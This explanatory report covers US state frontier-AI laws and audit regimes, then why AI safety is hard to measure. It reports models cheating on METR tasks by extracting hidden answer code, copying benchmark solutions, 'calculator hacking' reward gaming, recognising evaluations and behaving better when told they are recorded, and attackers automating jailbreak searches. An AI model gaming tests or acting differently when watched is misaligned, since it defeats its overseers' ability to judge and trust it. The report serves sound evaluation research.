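California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) describes it as the country's first standardised safety disclosure regime for frontier developers. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework (official digest in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The framework describes how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (SB 53 digest, also published by CalMatters).

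The wording requires a developer to describe its approach to standards but does not name a standard it must meet. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* suggests a stronger duty when it says the developer's framework must document its "alignment with national/international standards". A developer could probably comply by explaining that it considered the NIST framework and adopted parts of it. The law leaves room for standards to matter more later. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether the law's definitions still reflect widely accepted standards, among other things. But those definitions determine which companies the law covers, not how safe their models must be.

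New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law's definitions, thresholds and main requirements closely match those of the other two, so New York developers are also held mainly to frameworks they write themselves.

Illinois passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Developers, rather than the state, set the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, but they must explain how they define those thresholds and how they reduce the risk.

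Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and another promises only to "consider additional safeguards" for such a model. If both then release models that would give a novice the same substantial help, the first has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the second has probably complied. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case, because the Act gives private citizens no right to sue. A developer may also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

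### Who audits, and against what

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer then publishes the report with permitted redactions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws have no equivalent audit.

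The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In a financial audit, these standards govern how the auditor gathers evidence and stays independent, while separate accounting rules determine what the accounts should show. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of the accounting rules. An auditor in Illinois can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but cannot fail the developer for running tests that were too easy unless the framework or the statute required harder ones.

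It is also unclear who will carry out the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, note that the law creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. In their view, large accounting firms know how to check a company against its stated controls but have not yet built expertise in frontier models into their methods. Specialist laboratories have that expertise, but many have research relationships with the developers. The column overstates the problem with these relationships, because the Act bars an auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and not every research relationship involves one. The two also run an AI assurance company and would gain from the profession they want to see, but they are right that the law creates no licence.

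California has started to fill that gap. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An auditor that wants this designation must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

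No company has to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The audit therefore gives a developer some evidence that it took care, but less protection than the EU's presumption of conformity. Under the law, failure to comply with a standard also does not by itself create liability.

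AB 1405 is stricter with auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that state law requires for AI systems. They must follow "widely recognized industry standards" suited to the system, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where none exist, auditors can use their own methods. They must still tell the state which standards they apply and their grounds for calling their methods reliable, and their reports must describe what they could not assess. These disclosures will help a reader judge an audit, but two auditors could still test the same model differently and reach opposite conclusions.

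Illinois audits begin in January 2028, just as California's criteria for verifiers are due and a year before California's registry opens. The first audits will therefore probably rely on methods that auditors and developers work out between themselves.

### Following NIST as a legal defence

Texas is the clearest example of a state that ties a legal defence to the NIST framework. Its 2025 AI law, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intention of discriminating unlawfully. A company has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework and also discovers the violation itself through an internal review. Colorado's 2024 AI law included a similar defence for companies that found and fixed a violation and also followed the NIST framework or an equivalent, but in 2025 the state postponed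 the date the law would take effect.

The three frontier laws contain no such defence for following NIST. However, a clause in SB 315 could give some federal guidance legal force. Illinois officials must designate federal laws, regulations or "guidance documents" that are at least roughly as demanding as the Act on incident reporting and independent audits. A developer can then choose to follow a designated document, and Illinois will treat it as compliant with the Act to the extent that it does. If the developer falls short of the document, it violates the Act. Current NIST guidance would not qualify, because it requires no audits. But if a federal agency wrote guidance that qualified, Illinois could enforce it against developers who had chosen to follow it.

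### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and requesting a proposal for a national law to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so any override needs Congress or a court. Congress had not passed an override when California adopted its audit laws in September 2026.

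Supporters of a single federal law say companies should not have to follow different rules in each state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Skadden, calls the state laws an "emerging patchwork". For frontier developers, this concern is weaker than it sounds, because the three states largely copied one another. The main differences are additions such as the Illinois audit. A federal law that removed the state duties without replacing them would leave developers with only voluntary commitments.

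The most prominent such commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Like the Illinois law, the accord asks for an outside auditor, but it has no legal force. If a signatory dismissed its auditor, no regulator could fine it for breaking the accord. A signatory that falsely advertised its compliance, however, might face a federal claim for deceiving the public.

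### The dispute over voluntary standards

Supporters of voluntary, industry-led standards argue that companies know the technology best and will share what they know more readily with an agency that can't punish them. CAISI's access to unreleased models partly supports this view. NIST can also revise guidance without waiting for Congress, which is useful for products as new as AI agents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which represents businesses, calls NIST's role in bringing government and industry together to draft such documents "essential" to American leadership in AI.

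Guidance can also influence companies that never chose to adopt it. This can happen through procurement rules and, according to Pillsbury's advice to its clients, through what supervisors expect, especially in finance. For example, a bank might refuse to buy an AI agent whose maker ignores NIST's security advice.

Critics answer that voluntary standards work least well when the harm falls on outsiders. The bank has reason to demand a secure agent because it would lose money in a breach. An employer has less reason to demand fair hiring software, because most of the loss falls on the rejected applicant, who has no say in the purchase. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who have no contract with the developer. The agent initiative also emphasizes adoption, interoperability and American dominance, which suggests that it is mainly meant for buyers and makers.

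Each argument is persuasive for a different kind of standard. Companies that make AI agents lose customers if their products cannot work together, so they will probably adopt a good protocol even if no law requires it. They have less reason to accept a costly limit on releasing a model, particularly if competitors can ignore it.

The state laws partly solve this by making a company's promises binding, but they also make precise promises riskier. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois law, which allows fines against them for breaking their own frameworks. A lawyer reviewing such a framework has good reason to replace "we will not release" with "we will assess". Publication limits how far a developer can weaken the wording, since journalists, customers and rivals can read it. A shared numerical limit would remove the advantage of vague wording, because an auditor would hold every developer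 to the same figure. But no committee can set a sound limit without a known link between test scores and real harm, like the one behind the lead limit.

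## Why is it hard to measure whether an AI system is safe?

The lead limit works because the test behind it has three properties: validity (it measures something that toxicologists have linked to harm), repeatability (two laboratories testing the same sample get about the same number) and transfer to real use (the number holds for the food people go on to eat). An AI test can have one of these without the others. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, notes that a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, can give the same score every time while missing much of what it should measure.

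### Testing the same system twice

A standard needs a method that independent parties can apply with consistent results, and Bisconti and Galisai argue that we can't assume such a method exists for AI. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Engineers can suppress the randomness by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, and by keeping hardware and software versions constant. But the system they test then differs from the one customers use, where the provider spreads requests over many machines, the load varies and the model changes.

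Bisconti and Galisai want standards to define reproducibility as the stability of the measured property, because identical output is the wrong aim. Suppose the hiring software writes a short assessment of each applicant. The wording can differ between runs without harm, as long as the software rejects qualified people at the same rate. But software that always gives the same answer to the same CV might still change its answer when the applicant describes a career gap in other words. A laboratory would take a baseline with everything fixed, then vary the conditions that vary in production and report how much the result changes.

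Any test result has a margin of error. If a laboratory tests screening software on 500 qualified applicants and it rejects 20% of them, the true rate could plausibly be up to about 3.5 percentage points higher or lower. Two careful laboratories could therefore report 18% and 22% for the same software without contradicting each other. AI researchers often leave the margin out. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, only 16% of the papers in a review of 445 benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

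Updates cause a different problem, because a test result applies only to the version tested. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that a system will probably have changed by the time human assessors finish evaluating it. The paper, which advocates automated compliance checks, somewhat overstates the point, since a provider can freeze a version while assessors examine it. But many products contain models from other companies, which the provider may not be able to freeze. Repeating the full evaluation after every update can also cost too much, so a standard has to specify which changes require a new test.

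Two teams can test the same models on the same questions and get different results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared their scores with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, for the three models and 14 benchmarks that both had tested. On ten benchmarks the results agreed fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). On the other four the average was 0.25. Three models are too few for a precise comparison. The likely cause of the disagreement was that HELM showed the models a few worked examples before each question and the newer study did not. The models then formatted their answers differently, and the scoring program accepted only exact matches. A laboratory could easily fail to report whether it used worked examples.

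### How the test set-up changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games in which an AI system must work out the rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came mostly from the harness, the software that passes the games to the model and controls what it can remember. Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so earlier work stays available.

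The table gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A tester using the Standard harness could report anything from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on this one setting, but the setting hardly changes the result with the Provider Adapter.

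OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, so it has a stake in its advice to test models with the settings its own products use. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found the same pattern with Astra.

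ARC Prize now reports results from both the Standard harness, which compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter, which measures what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. A buyer comparing two products might prefer the Standard harness. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack needs the strongest set-up available, because an attacker will use it too and a weaker harness would understate the risk.

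Readers can easily miss the difference. Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the lower figure came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this comparison without the caveat.

### What counts as success

Testers also have to decide which attempts to count. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test included more than 100 tasks, which take a person anywhere from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

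The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

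None of these rules is clearly right. A model that steals an answer has not shown that it can do the task, but counting the theft as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have succeeded honestly. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. It therefore judged that the model did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The judgement may well be correct, but another evaluator could not reproduce it by rerunning the test.

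### Why safety rules measure capability

ARC-AGI-3 and the time horizon measure capability, or what a model can do, rather than safety. A very capable model may behave well, and a weak one can still insult a customer or reject a good applicant.

Safety thresholds often depend on capability because a model that cannot do something dangerous is safe in that respect, whatever its users want. METR focused on capability for this reason. It thinks limited capability does more than alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) to prevent catastrophic loss of control with current models, but it expects alignment to matter more as models improve.

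This reasoning works in only one direction, since high capability does not prove that a model will cause harm. It is also little help in assessing the everyday risks the AI Act covers. Any software that can rank job applicants can rank them unfairly, so its provider has to measure how it ranks them in practice.

### Faulty tests

AI systems are hard to measure even on software tasks, which ought to be among the easiest to score because a program can check whether the code works. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%.

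OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected code that worked. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

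OpenAI audited only the problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, so the leading models had little room left for genuine improvement.

The models had also been trained on some of the answers. The problems come from public code, which developers use as training data, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce original fixes or exact details of problem statements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so nobody can work out a model's true ability from its total score.

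OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best models had by then reached 80.3%, so if that estimate is right, at least ten percentage points of their score came from broken tasks. Some tests may have been too lenient and passed incomplete work, or models may have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models took solutions from the projects' change histories.

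OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, so faults in coding tests can also affect safety decisions. A test that rejects correct answers can understate a model's ability and make it appear to be below a threshold it has crossed.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

Safety is hard to benchmark because no program can check whether an answer is fair. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of roughly 210 safety benchmarks, describes their scores as a proxy of a proxy, because designers first turn an idea such as fairness into a list of prompts and then turn the answers into a number. Only 38% of the benchmarks explicitly based their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In 68%, the model answered a single message, although people usually have longer conversations with chatbots.

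These weaknesses are common across the field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the review of 445 benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues mentioned above, found that about half the papers discussed whether their test was valid, and nearly every paper was weak in at least one area. The review covered mainly peer-reviewed academic work, so it leaves out many of the tests AI companies run internally.

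Desai and colleagues checked validity by comparing the results of different tests. Two tests of bias should rank a set of AI models in roughly the same order, just as two working thermometers should rank a set of rooms in the same order from cold to warm. A test of bias should agree less well with a test of reasoning. They ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models, then set aside eight on which the models' scores barely differed or the answer format distorted the results.

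The capability tests mostly agreed with one another, but the safety tests often did not. Many pairs of bias tests had correlations near or below zero, as did many pairs of tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Agreement also depended on how the tests were scored, and a shared answer format predicted it about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

One widely reported measure of bias, the accuracy score on a benchmark called BBQ, behaved more like a test of reasoning. Its correlation with reasoning tests was on average 0.15 higher than with other bias tests. A typical question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model may answer "the man" because of a stereotype or because it is bad at noticing missing information. If the maker of the hiring software switches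 to a model that reasons better, the software's bias score could improve even if it treats women no more fairly.

Good tests of bias can disagree because, as Desai and colleagues point out, "bias" may cover several unrelated things. Low agreement is still a problem for a standard. If a clause simply required providers to use "a recognised bias benchmark", each could choose the one on which its product does best.

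### Why rare failures need so many trials

Engineers can show that a bridge is strong enough partly by calculation, because they understand how steel carries a load. Bisconti and Galisai note that for many AI systems there is no comparable explanation that engineers would accept as proof of safety. The evidence has to come largely from trials, which are a slow way to learn about rare events.

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

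(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is about p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If people use the system 10 million times, a failure rate at that bound would mean 30,000 failures. The real number may be far lower, even zero, but 1,000 trials are too few to show that.

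To show that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a laboratory needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total. These figures assume that the laboratory detects every failure. If its scoring method detects only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no detected failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Running 30,000 trials is practical when each one is a single chatbot reply, but much harder when each one takes an AI agent hours or needs a doctor to judge the answer.

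### When users look for weaknesses

The rule of three also applies only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand versions of the same polite question are not a thousand independent trials, and typical questions do not resemble those asked by people who want the system to fail.

Suppose one in 10,000 variations of a forbidden request gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. An attacker who writes a program to try 10,000 random variations has about a 63% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then reuse it and post it online. For people who have seen the post, the failure rate may be close to 100%, even though ordinary users almost never encounter the problem. Tests that use only ordinary requests would not reveal this, however many were run.

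Laboratories employ red teams, people who attack a system on purpose. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to include such testing, but they consider it inherently difficult to specify precisely enough for independent laboratories to get similar results. A team's success depends on its skill, the time it has and the attacks known at the time. If the team finds no flaws, the system may be robust, or the team may have been unlucky or inexperienced.

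### When a model recognises the test

An AI model, unlike a piece of steel, may behave differently in a test than in real use, because it may be able to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

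This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they notice unprompted or behave differently as a result. *HarvestBench* (2026) measured the effect on behaviour in a game in which AI agents can give something up to avoid killing simulated animals. The researchers ran the game 30 times with each of several briefings. Claude Sonnet 5 killed 19% of the animals, but 10% when the briefing added only that this was an evaluation and that the agent's actions were being recorded. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, showed no statistically significant change.

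Animals in a game are very different from job applicants, and the researchers told the models about the evaluation rather than letting them work it out. The paper argues that test recognition does not explain most of the mercy it observed. But the Sonnet result shows why extra trials cannot solve this problem. A laboratory that announced its test and ran it 30,000 times would get a very precise estimate of how the model behaves when it knows about the test, but the model's behaviour in ordinary use could be twice as bad.

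Other studies disagree about how much it matters whether a model recognises a test. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed patterns inside the model associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that suspicion had been improving its conduct. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Both findings could be right, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

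Evaluators already face this difficulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites a case reported by Anthropic in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. More realistic tests would help only up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to AI. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details.

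### From the laboratory to real use

Few evaluators have been able to compare test results with what happened after release, because companies keep the records of real use to themselves. One exception is an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). It took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had a new model write it instead. It counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and compared the counts with those after release. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

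One study compared a simulation with a common kind of safety test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half after release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. The simulation's estimates of how often misbehaviour would occur were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

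The method also failed badly once, predicting that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training rewards, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions of real use closely enough. The method also did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, since many rates hardly changed. And it can miss new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 replies, the limit given by the rule of three for 100,000 trials.

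A small company could not easily copy this approach. The maker of new hiring software, for example, has no earlier conversations to replay. The software's effects also depend on the people who use it. Bisconti and Galisai make this point about a system that predicts when machines will break, where the risk comes from how operators interpret the predictions and whether false alarms teach them to ignore it. Similarly, one recruiter may treat the hiring software's ranking as one opinion among several, while another may read only the top ten CVs. Software with the same error rate in the laboratory would cause more applicants to be wrongly rejected when recruiters read only the top ten.

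### What laboratories can already measure

Measurement works best when failures are common, the use is narrow and people agree on the right answer. Other parties can already repeat some well-documented tests, which is a basic requirement. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, reports that it reproduced OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 on that benchmark. CAIS published its set-up, including the hardware, because that may affect the scores. This makes the score repeatable but does not fix the benchmark's broken tasks.

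Some safety tests measure what their names suggest. Desai and colleagues found that tests of refusal are clearly distinguishable from tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model wrongly turns down harmless requests. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. A laboratory that reports both figures can therefore distinguish a careful model from one that refuses almost everything.

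The hiring software is well suited to measurement if experts can first agree which applicants in a test set are qualified. With 5,000 qualified men and 5,000 qualified women, and a rejection rate of around 20%, a laboratory could measure the gap in rejection rates between the two groups to within about 1.6 percentage points. It could repeat the test after every update and check the result against the software's real decisions. People would still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

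## Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Even if a laboratory could measure every error an AI system makes, someone would still have to decide which errors to accept. For example, software might screen 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill, and give each a risk score. Its provider chooses the score at which it raises an alarm. At a low cut-off (setting A), the software catches 49 of the ill patients but raises false alarms about 190 healthy ones. At a higher cut-off (setting B), it catches 45 and raises 38 false alarms. The last column of the table adds a useless program that calls everyone healthy.

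| | Setting A | Setting B | Everyone "healthy" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ill patients caught | 49 | 45 | 0 |
| Ill patients missed | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| False alarms | 190 | 38 | 0 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 80.9% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| Recall (share of ill patients caught) | 98% | 90% | 0% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are right) | 20.5% | 54.2% | no alarms |

Setting B is more accurate than setting A, but it misses five times as many ill people. Even the useless program is more accurate than setting A. Healthy people make up 95% of the group, so the accuracy figure depends mostly on how many of them the software classifies correctly.

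Switching from B to A finds four more ill patients but causes 152 more false alarms, or 38 for each extra patient found. Anyone who thinks that missing an ill patient is worse than 38 false alarms should choose A. A laboratory can work out this ratio, but it can't determine whether the trade is worth making. Catching an aggressive cancer is worth 38 false alarms if a cheap blood test settles each one within a day, but it may not be if the next step is surgery.

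### What an accuracy requirement leaves open

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". The Commission's standardisation request defines accuracy as how well a system performs the task it was designed for, which is broader than the statistical measure in the table. The provider of the screening software may therefore choose setting A, but it must list the measures it used and justify them in its technical documentation.

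*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) divides the provider's decision into four choices: which measure to use, how to combine several measures, which data to test on, and what score is good enough. It works through the law and statistics of each choice for software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles. It starts with an app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that a program that never detected it could score about as well across the whole population.

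A provider can correct for this by counting each missed cancer as several errors, but it then has to choose how many. In the screening example, setting A scores better only if each missed cancer counts as more than 38 errors. Some ethicists object to any such number because it puts a patient's death and the health system's efficiency on the same scale.

Combined measures can hide the multiplier. The F-score merges recall and precision into one number, using a parameter, β, to set how much more recall counts. Developers who want to favour recall often set β to 2. In the screening example, setting B still scores much higher than setting A at that value (0.80 against 0.56), and A scores higher only when β exceeds about 5.8. Someone who read "β = 2" in the provider's documentation would probably assume that the provider had put ill patients first. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see advantages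 in reporting the measures separately. This makes the trade-off visible, though the provider then has to set a limit for each measure.

The choice of test data matters because melanoma can look different in different populations. Developers usually try to give the test set the right proportions of men and women, ethnic groups, ages and diagnoses. Getting all the combinations right takes a very large dataset, so they often settle for getting each proportion right on its own. The test result may be unreliable for a smaller group, such as Black women. Suppose ten of the 50 ill patients in the screening example have dark skin, and all five patients missed at setting B are among them. The software would catch half of the ill patients with dark skin and all the others, but its overall recall would still be 90%.

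To decide what score is good enough, a provider might compare the software with a dermatologist. But some dermatologists are more accurate than others, so the provider has to choose between the average one and the best. The score needed also depends on how the software is used. If a hospital uses it to replace yearly checks by a dermatologist for high-risk patients, it should do better than the dermatologist. If family doctors use it as an extra check on patients who would not otherwise see a specialist, a lower score may be enough.

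Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work, and they expect the planned accuracy standard, prEN 18229-2, to cover mostly procedure. Their paper analyses the law and published research, so it doesn't show how often providers choose badly in practice. The conclusion about thresholds is convincing for high-risk systems as a whole, but less so for a single use. For example, a committee of doctors and patients could probably agree on a minimum recall for software that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check.

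### Why one standard cannot choose for every sector

The better setting for the same software can depend on where it is used. Suppose a public screening programme uses the software on 10,000 people, of whom 50 are ill. Setting A still catches four more of them than setting B, but it now raises 1,592 more false alarms, or 398 for each extra patient. A specialist clinic could reasonably choose A while the screening programme chose B.

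In other sectors the errors have different consequences. When police use face recognition to look for a suspect in a crowd, a false alarm can lead officers to stop an innocent person. When hiring software rejects a good applicant, that person loses a job, whereas shortlisting a poor one wastes the employer's time on an interview. A horizontal standard that required every provider to maximise recall would suit the specialist clinic, but it would lead the police to stop many more innocent people. If the standard required everyone to maximise accuracy instead, the clinic would have to use setting B.

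Robustness, or whether a system keeps working when conditions change, raises the same problem. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) notes that an international document already adopted in Europe defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No real system can do that. In their view, a usable definition has to state which part of the performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

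To illustrate this, they compare two published studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. In one, researchers tried to mislead a system that finds kidney cancer in tissue samples by altering the images with six methods of attack. In the other, researchers trained a system to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams measured how much worse their system became at telling ill patients from healthy ones. But researchers could not learn from the attacks whether a system works on patients from another country, or from the American X-rays whether someone could deliberately fool it.

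The comparison shows what two research teams chose to test, but a hospital may need more than that. A kidney cancer system also has to work on samples from other hospitals, and a horizontal standard could require both kinds of test. It is harder to decide how large a drop in performance to tolerate. Tamponi and colleagues argue that this limit depends on the setting and should be stricter where errors do more damage, as in clinical decisions.

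The committee has also received conflicting advice about how specific its standards should be. The Joint Research Centre wants a small number of requirements that apply to every sector and are still clear and prescriptive, a combination that Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. Under the more modest standardisation request, a standard that cannot cover every use should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them. A provider would then have fewer ways to test its system but would still choose among them.

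### Fairness rules that stop at the border

People disagree about fairness even when they agree about the facts. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about international standards, using bias in large language models as their example. They chose people with different positions, including committee members, staff of rival industry groups, and users of standards in government and companies. The interviews therefore show the range of opinion but not how common each opinion is.

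One interviewee gave the example of the American "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that selecting one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group may indicate discrimination. If hiring software shortlists 50 of every 100 men, for example, the threshold is 40 of every 100 women. According to the interviewee, deploying a system that followed a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom because of its equality laws. Even in the United States, meeting the threshold does not guarantee that an employer is acting lawfully. If an international committee adopted the rule, it would be applying one country's rough test in places where the test has no legal standing.

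Many of the interviewees doubted that standards bodies are equipped for such questions. These bodies expect members to argue on technical grounds, and they are used to deciding what counts as a proper procedure. Other interviewees thought the bodies could still give technical guidance without taking an ethical position. An ISO/IEC technical report on bias does this by treating bias as a special case of an accuracy problem and avoiding the concept of fairness. That makes bias easier to measure, but it misses cases where accurate software is unfair, such as software that correctly predicts whom a prejudiced employer would have hired.

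Language models make the problem harder because they produce text. A tester can count how many men and women hiring software shortlists, but with a chatbot the tester also has to judge whether its answers stereotype people, in many languages and in uses its developer may never have considered.

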